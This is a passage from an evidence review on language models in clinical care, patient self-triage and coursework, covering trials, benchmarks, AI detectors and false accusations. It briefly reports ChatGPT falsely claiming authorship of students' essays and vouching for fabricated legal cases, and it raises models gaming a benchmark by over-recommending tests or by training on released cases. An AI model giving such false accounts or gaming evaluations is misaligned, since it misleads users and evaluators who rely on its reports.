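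Several features of NOHARM probably inflate the error rates. The grader may count an action as missing when the plan only implies it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and the team selected them for clinical significance. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

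The benchmark may also penalize long lists of tests too little, because the physicians rated harm to the patient and ignored cost, so a plan loses little for an unnecessary test that they considered harmless. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as physicians' choices. A model could reduce its omissions by recommending more of everything, at the patient's or insurer's expense.

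Training on the published answers is less of a worry. The team released 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. They deliberately trained or prompted two models with the released cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those cases but much worse on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed that pattern.

Having one model review another's plan beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more, and a weak reviewer could make a good plan worse.

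### Doctors working with GPT-5.4

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested the assumption that a doctor will supply what the model leaves out. Their study included 101 American doctors in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice. Each doctor wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The team varied the order and graded all 606 plans the same way it had graded the models' plans.

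The doctors scored higher with access to AI, whether GPT-5.4 or a tool of their choice. The gap was larger between those who actually used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison is less reliable because better or more diligent doctors may have been more likely to use it.

Even with help, the doctors scored below leading models working alone. Those who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not write better plans. Doctors often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both their actual scores and GPT-5.4's, so the doctors also knew things the model had missed.

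Part of this gap may reflect how doctors write. A busy doctor leaves out obvious steps that a model lists, and listing them raises the score. But the instructions asked both doctors and models to be complete, and specialists had judged the actions that doctors left out to be appropriate. Having doctors read a model's answer and then write their own plan from memory is evidently a poor way to combine doctors and models.

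An earlier trial found a smaller gap between doctors and the model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases between November 2023 and April 2024. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so they can't show a trend, but the gap would grow in this way if models were improving faster than doctors were getting better at using them.

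### Clinics in Nairobi

Tests on written cases can't measure whether patients get better or worse. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. Penda gave about half of its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o.

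AI Consult reads the notes as the clinician types them. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one if it has advice that the clinician may open. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes the decision. An earlier version relied on clinicians thinking to ask for advice, a weakness this design avoids.

Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 of the visits. The error rates below follow from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error:

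| Type of error | Relative reduction (%) | Visits with an error, no tool (%) | Visits with an error, with tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32 | 28 | 19 |
| Tests | 10 | 35 | 31 |
| Diagnosis | 16 | 35 | 29 |
| Treatment | 13 | 57 | 49 |

In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. If raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits and more than 95% of patients recovered anyway, most of those errors can't have affected recovery within a week. Many of the patients presumably had illnesses that pass without treatment.

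Patients' reports can also mislead. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), probably because they had got what they wanted.

The clinicians, like the American doctors, at first ignored much of the advice. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with others. The rate fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at 40% in the other group. One infant in the tool group died after red warnings about low oxygen, which the clinician may never have seen because the display was still unreliable. A young adult in the other group died after warnings that the tool recorded but did not show.

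OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The tool group's visits were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stricter test between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and counted treatment failures among the patients over the next 14 days.

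Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the tool group's patients and 9% of the other group's, and such imbalances can hide a benefit or make one appear where there is none. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

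Clinicians with the tool kept better records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated these clinicians' diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly than those of clinicians without it. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28%. Nobody coached the clinicians this time, so the trial may underestimate what the tool could do where clinicians take more notice of it.

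Averages over two weeks also miss rare successes that matter a great deal to families, because a few such cases among thousands of coughs and fevers would hardly change a failure rate. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

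Google's AMIE, a system that talks to patients itself, took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital's clinic while physicians watched, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds agreed beforehand, but they corrected or added to as many as six. With a sample this small, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3%. The study's design can't fully support the headline of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), because there was no comparison group and Google's parent company paid for the study.

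### Linking scores to patients

A trial of one model can show whether that model helps, but to show that a score predicts patient outcomes, researchers would need to compare how patients fared with several models that have different scores. Penda's tool can run on any model, so a trial could give some clinicians a version using a model with a low NOHARM score and others a version using a model with a high score, with the same display and coaching. If the better-scoring model did not reduce errors in the clinic, there would be little reason to expect it to improve health.

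Measuring health takes far more patients than measuring errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. To detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial had. Hospital admissions and deaths affected fewer than 0.4% of its patients. Detecting a reduction of a quarter in those would take about 120,000 patients in total, in line with Agweyu and colleagues' estimate of more than 100,000. Both numbers would rise further because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

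A trial among sicker patients could be smaller, since more of them would have a bad outcome to prevent. Researchers could also start with old consultations whose outcomes are known. They would grade each doctor's plan with NOHARM's method and check whether patients whose plan lacked a "severe" action later needed emergency care more often than similar patients whose plan included it. They would have to compare people with the same condition at the same stage, because sicker patients need more actions, which gives doctors more chances to omit one.

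## What happens when the public asks for medical advice

In the Kenyan clinics, a trained clinician described each case to the model and decided what to do with its advice. People who ask a chatbot at home do both themselves. In a large randomised trial from 2024, the models usually recognised the illness when given the full facts, but people who consulted them chose the right care no more often than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Newer models give safer answers to written questions. It is still unclear whether people who use them make better decisions, or whether chatbots help people who have no doctor.

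### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 1,298 British adults, run from Oxford between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten short cases, from hay fever to a bleed around the brain. For each, they agreed on the right disposition (what care to seek) from five options: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each case. The cases included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

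The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two cases, choosing what care to seek, if any, and naming the conditions behind that choice. Each group supplied 600 answers in total.

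The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models. The last column shows how often each model named a relevant condition when a participant described the case.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone (%) | Right disposition, model alone (%) | Relevant condition, in conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

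Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right disposition about as often as the model users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If the model users named one in a third of cases, the control group did so in about 47%.

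On the project's website, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with language models. That is true for naming conditions, but the trial found no significant difference in choosing what care to seek, which matters more for safety. With 600 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

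The scoring also exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This gave a model that listed many conditions an advantage over participants, who listed 1.33 on average. The gap in disposition, where everyone had to choose one option, is much smaller.

### Where the information got lost

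Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In one conversation, the model gave an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in Britain.

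The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants did in their answers afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing the correct ones.

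Developers can test a chatbot more cheaply by having a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in 300 conversations about the same cases. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their success on a case was only weakly related to people's success in choosing a disposition and unrelated to their success in naming conditions, so the simulations were also a poor guide to which cases people would find hard.

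In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, the simulated patients chose correctly either every time or never, while real participants varied. This is likely because GPT-4o, which played the patients, had the whole case in its prompt and restated it in plain words, so it rarely left out a symptom or fixed on one explanation. Exam questions were no better at predicting how real users would do. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on licensing questions about a condition, while its users scored below 20% on the matching case.

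### Old models, imagined illness and untrained users

All three models are now long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. A newer model could help by asking for the missing facts and ending with one clear recommendation, but a test that supplies the full case measures neither skill. Web search alone was not enough, since people who used Command R+, which searches the web, did no better than the other participants.

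The participants were not ill, but were paid £2.25 to report symptoms from a written case. Someone in pain can answer questions that the case does not cover, and has much more reason to read the reply carefully. But fear can make people leave things out, whereas these participants had every relevant fact in front of them. The trial could therefore have underestimated or overestimated how well real patients would do. Most of the conditions were also common, and a chatbot may add more when the illness is rare and a web search turns up little.

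Training might help, as Flashman suggested in his commentary on the trial. A short lesson could teach people to describe all their symptoms and ask open questions. But most people who ask chatbots for medical advice have had no such lesson, so the result for untrained users is the relevant one for current products.

Newer models do better on written questions, though they still make dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With only 50 responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 2% to 19%. The test did not have patients interpret the advice, which is the step where the Oxford participants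 lost the most accuracy.

In Google's study of its AMIE system, real patients talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggested diagnoses matched the final one in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. AMIE interviews the patient, which should reduce the problem of missing facts. But every patient had an appointment, and a doctor received the transcript beforehand, so the study can't show what people would do with the advice on their own.

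### One question, one answer

Many people ask a single question and act on the reply. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots answer such questions. They used 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and pasted each one into four public chatbots between September and December 2024. Doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and called an answer problematic if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply.

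They judged 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama (nearly all from version 3.1). Between 5.0% (Claude) and 13.5% (GPT-4o) of a chatbot's answers could harm someone who followed the advice. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, while nine questions got no acceptable answer from any of them.

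The chatbots' most common fault was failing to ask for a fact that would change the advice. When asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice, but babies under six months should not have water. It also suggested gently shaking a child's head to get modelling dough out of an ear, which could injure an infant. All four chatbots struggled with a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. These failures match what happened in the Oxford conversations, where people left out facts they didn't know mattered and the chatbots answered without them.

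Only one doctor rated each answer, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect that far fewer than 5% of doctors' answers are unsafe, because doctors know the patient and can see the medical record, but the researchers did not measure this. They also ended each exchange after one reply, whereas a user who mentioned the baby's age in a follow-up message might have received safer advice.

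Nicholas Tiller and colleagues found that half of chatbots' medical answers were problematic, a widely reported result published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 as *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, reports that they rated 30% "somewhat" problematic and 20% "highly" problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

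Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. The models were also old, since PsyPost lists a version of ChatGPT from November 2022 and one of Grok from August 2024. The 20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often today's chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions.

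### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can connect to a user's medical records and wellness apps. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judges how urgently a patient needs care, which doctors call triage. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as blood tests. They then varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

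Among cases with a single right answer, the model was correct for 93.0% of those that needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of those that needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It did much worse on the least and most urgent cases. It told 64.8% of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and it recommended less urgent care than was needed in 33 of 64 emergencies (52%).

The 52% error rate, which made headlines, came from 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling both tests gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Both percentages depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is an error rate for emergencies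 in general.

According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, a company spokesperson objected that ChatGPT Health is meant for ongoing conversations, where people can add details and ask follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a related objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the study's 60 basic vignettes through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The last column covers the four emergency vignettes.

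| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable, all cases (%) | Not urgent enough, emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 84.4 | 20.8 |

When the case was written in a patient's style, the error rate in emergencies was 50% for free-text answers and 21% for single-letter answers. All the free-text answers counted as errors recommended same-day care, often adding a reason to go to the emergency department immediately, such as high blood sugar. The scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the language models that scored the answers put these in the less urgent category. A doctor reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe.

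About 60% of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. A test that stops after one reply therefore scores the start of a conversation as if it were the final advice.

These results undermine the 52% as a measure of dangerous advice, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. An earlier version of their paper argued that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but they withdrew that argument after their fuller experiment failed to support it. Advice to go to hospital if blood sugar is high only helps someone who reads that far, has a meter and uses it. The Oxford participants often failed to act on good suggestions in their conversations.

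The answer format is a less convincing explanation for ChatGPT Health's inconsistent display of a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when only symptoms were described, but in none of the 16 when normal blood test results were added. It appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It also appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one, so a user can't know when such a safeguard will work.

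### The bromide case

In August 2025, Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

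He went to hospital because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when the normal maximum is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The doctors never saw the conversation and had only his account, which was that he had read that bromide could replace chloride. They thought the answer was probably about some other purpose, such as cleaning. Judging by the dates, he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

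Their experiment makes his account plausible, but a model's answers vary and also depend on what the user has already typed. Nobody knows whether he told ChatGPT that he planned to eat the replacement, whether its answer included a warning, or whether other websites influenced him.

A single case can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest what to test. This one suggests testing whether current chatbots ask what a chemical substitute is for before naming one. It can't show how often such harm happens, because that requires knowing how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It also can't show that the man would have been safe with a search engine.

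The same limits apply to success stories, such as the one Draelos and colleagues mention in which ChatGPT is said to have identified a boy's rare spinal condition. They also point out that harm may be underreported, because after a catastrophe few people will think to look through the patient's chat history.

### When care is far away, slow or costly

Few of these tests compare a chatbot with the care that people can get. According to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* attributes the growing use of chatbots more to patients being unable to get care than to a taste for technology. The KFF survey described earlier supports this for a minority of users, who gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that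 "the need for these tools is real".

OpenAI counts about 580,000 health messages a week from places more than 30 minutes from a hospital, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). That is about 83,000 a day, a small part of ChatGPT's health traffic even if the count covers only the United States. Clinic hours seem to matter more than distance, since most American health conversations happen when clinics are closed.

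These figures show that people need help, but not that chatbots provide it. The most direct evidence of benefit is a study by Cotte and colleagues, which tracked the care people intended to seek and the care they actually used after an AI symptom assessment. According to Xi's summary for the website 2 Minute Medicine (2026), the assessment left people less unsure what to do, and they chose more suitable care. The result may not apply to chatbots, because many symptom checkers ask a structured set of questions, so users don't have to guess which facts matter.

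Kohane's comparison with no doctor at all should also account for search engines, which are usually available to anyone who can open a chatbot. In the Oxford trial, the chatbots of 2024 did not improve on search engines. The participants lived in a country with free healthcare and a well-known public health website, so the results are less informative about uninsured people who must decide whether a visit is worth the bill. Such people may be unable to follow even correct advice to see a doctor.

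Web search has also changed since 2024. Search pages now often begin with an AI summary, and the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) warns that these summaries contain errors too. If the control group in a new trial searched the web as usual, the trial would partly compare one language model with another.

### Rules and products in 2026

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn’t intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew reports. Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that millions of people use such tools for triage anyway. They suggest that regulators may need to require safety evaluations before release, as they do for medical devices. In a university statement quoted by mivision (2026), the Oxford researchers compare the testing they want to clinical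 trials of new medicines.

The rules adopted so far are narrower. California's Assembly Bill 489, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits AI products from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not. This could stop some people from trusting a chatbot too much, but none of the failures described above depended on a chatbot posing as a doctor.

Companies have moved faster than lawmakers. When the triage test appeared in February, OpenAI said it was limiting access to ChatGPT Health while it worked on safety, but by July it had made the product widely available. Connecting medical records could prevent some errors. For example, Gemini advised people with high blood pressure to eat more potassium, which can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A medical record would show the kidney disease, but not symptoms that began that morning.

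The US government now offers its own chatbot, America.gov. Céline Gounder, a doctor, asked it 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines, and reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it gave both correct and incorrect answers. A wrong answer from America.gov could do more damage than one from a private company's chatbot, because people may take it for official advice.

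### A trial with real symptoms

Researchers could recruit people with new symptoms when they phone a nurse advice line or visit a health service's website. They would randomly assign each person to a current chatbot, a version of it that must ask about the symptoms before it answers, or a web search without AI summaries. Each person would record what care they planned to seek. A nurse would then speak to everyone straight away, so that bad advice harmed nobody. Doctors who did not know which tool each person had used would later judge what care that person should have sought, based on the nurse's notes and any examination.

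By the formula in the previous section, each group would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct dispositions from 43% to 50%. Detecting an improvement in how people respond to emergencies would take a much larger trial. Suppose that 2% of callers have an emergency, and that a better tool would cut the share of those callers who plan to wait too long from 20% to 10%. Each group would need about 200 emergencies, and therefore nearly 10,000 people.

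The nurse's call would itself change what people do next, so a second study would have to measure what they do without it. Researchers could offer a free chatbot to a random half of patients who are on a waiting list for a doctor or have no regular doctor, then compare the two halves' visits, delays, costs and health over several months. If they also included people who could easily see a doctor, they would learn how many of them skipped a visit they needed, which advocates of access have rarely estimated. With participants' permission, they would keep every conversation and record the model's version, so that doctors could read what the chatbot had said if someone came to harm.

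## Coursework, plagiarism and learning

Even a correct answer can do harm in coursework, because teachers set the work for the practice it gives. In medicine and law, harm comes mostly from information that is wrong, incomplete or misunderstood. Trials so far partly support the concern about lost practice. Students who practised maths with an open chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who practised without one. Tutoring programs built on similar models have done better, and in some trials students learned at least as much from them as from people. Correct output can also contain someone else's ideas without credit, which users and plagiarism software are both likely to miss.

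### Three things called plagiarism

A student who submits generated text as their own misleads the teacher about who did the work. Many universities treat this as a separate offence from copying because it doesn't necessarily harm another author.

A model can also reproduce another person's words or ideas without credit. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. Few texts appear online as often as Harry Potter, so word-for-word copying of an ordinary article is much less likely. Copied ideas are harder to rule out, because the wording can be new.

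A user may unknowingly pass on material that a language model has copied. Journals still hold the author responsible, as they do for an invented reference. A student could also be held responsible, even after following every rule their course has on AI.

### From bans to everyday use

Schools first tried to keep chatbots out. The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT less than a month after its release in November 2022, and New York City's schools followed in January 2023. In February the University of Hong Kong told students that it would treat unauthorised use as plagiarism. The school blocks did not stop students from using ChatGPT on phones and home computers. New York lifted its ban in May 2023, and its schools chancellor, David Banks, attributed the original decision to "knee-jerk fear". The schools in Walla Walla, Washington, also dropped their ban and held a day-long workshop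 for teachers on using ChatGPT.

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,041 British undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* and found that 88% had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. They mostly used it to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest ideas, but 18% had put generated text directly into their work. Among American teenagers, the Pew Research Center found that 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, twice the share in 2023.

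Universities confirm very few cases of misconduct by comparison. The *Guardian* asked British universities for their records and reported in June 2025 that they had confirmed almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in the 2023–24 academic year. The rate was 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before, and partial figures for 2024–25 pointed to about 7.5. More than a quarter of the universities did not yet record AI misuse separately.

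Ordinary plagiarism fell instead, from 15.2 cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 to a projected 8.5 the following year. The combined rate for the two kinds fell from about 20 to 16. Software that looks for matching text catches copying but finds little to match in a newly generated essay, so the decline probably does not mean that students became more honest.

The survey suggests that the records miss many violations. If 18% of students put generated text into their work, and even a tenth of those students broke their course's rules, that would be 18 per 1,000, more than twice the rate of confirmed cases.

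In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted unedited GPT-4 answers to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers. The markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions, and graded the GPT-4 answers about half a classification higher than real students' work.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. The software runs the text through a language model and calculates its perplexity:

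perplexity = p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p is the probability of the whole passage and n is the number of tokens. If the model gave each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and at one in fifty it would be 50. The detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. Chatbots mostly pick likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity. A person who writes in common words and simple sentences also produces low-perplexity text.

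Newer detectors are mostly classifiers trained on many examples of human and generated writing. They can pick up much subtler patterns, but a teacher can't easily find out why one flagged a particular essay. With watermarking, the chatbot's developer makes the software favour certain tokens in a secret pattern, which a matching program can find later. Watermarking does not cover models whose developers don't take part, and heavy rewriting weakens the pattern.

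Early AI detectors put honest students at risk of false accusations, especially those who weren't native English speakers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average false alarm rate was 61.3%, and 97.8% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false alarm rate fell to 11.6%, so students could have made their own writing less likely to be flagged by using ChatGPT to edit it.

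The best detectors have become much better since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial products and an older open-source one on 1,992 human passages and on generated versions of them. On medium and long passages, Pangram, one of the commercial products, almost never flagged human writing or missed generated text. The open-source detector wrongly flagged at least 30% of the human writing. The human passages included news articles, reviews and CVs, so the results may not hold for student essays, particularly those by non-native speakers.

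Of the two 2026 studies of American court complaints described earlier, one found almost no false alarms. The other showed that a detector's results depend heavily on its settings, so a university that buys a good detector can still configure it badly.

People can also be good at detecting AI-generated text. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked five people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Few markers have that much experience with ChatGPT, and none can give each essay to five colleagues.

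### What a false alarm costs

Even a low false alarm rate can lead to many false accusations when a university checks thousands of essays. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, put the false alarm rate of its AI detector at 1%. In 2023, Vanderbilt University calculated that this rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in 2022, and it switched the detector off.

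The chance that a flagged student cheated depends on how many others cheat. Suppose a detector flags 80% of generated essays and 1% of honest ones. If students submit 10,000 honest essays and 1,000 generated ones, it flags 100 honest essays and 800 generated ones, so one accusation in nine is false. If only 100 essays are generated, it still flags 100 honest essays but only 80 generated ones, so more than half of the accusations are false.

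If an AI detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who writes 30 honest essays over a degree would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of being flagged at least once, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one essay over the student's style is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then be falsely accused, but those who were would face several accusations, and a committee might take the repetition as proof of cheating.

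Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to a 2025 report by the broadcaster ABC. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and some students waited months for a decision. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text is a worse test than using a detector. In 2023 an instructor at a Texas A&M campus asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and it answered yes for all of them. The lawyer in *Mata* made much the same mistake that spring when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real.

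### What universities and regulators advise

Most official advice has moved from catching generated text to changing assessments. Australia's university regulator, TEQSA, takes the firmest position. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), it advises universities to assume they cannot reliably detect AI in unsupervised work. They can check what students know at selected points across a whole degree, include at least one secure assessment in every subject, or combine the two.

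The University of Sydney divides its assessments into "secure" and "open" ones. Secure assessments are supervised, and the teacher decides whether students may use AI. Students may use it in open assessments, because the university does not think it could enforce a ban. Britain's Russell Group of research universities agreed on principles in 2023 that commit its members to teaching staff and students how to use AI, and to adapting their assessments. For school exams, Britain's Joint Council for Qualifications tells teachers to accept only work that they believe is the student's own, and to treat an AI detector's result as one piece of evidence among several.

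Some teachers have also returned to older methods of assessment, such as handwritten essays and oral exams on submitted work. An oral exam works well against both generated text and invented references, since a student who has not read a source can say little about it. However, examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes an examiner 50 hours, before any marking. Supervised exams take less time, but they can't replace a long research essay, which requires weeks of reading.

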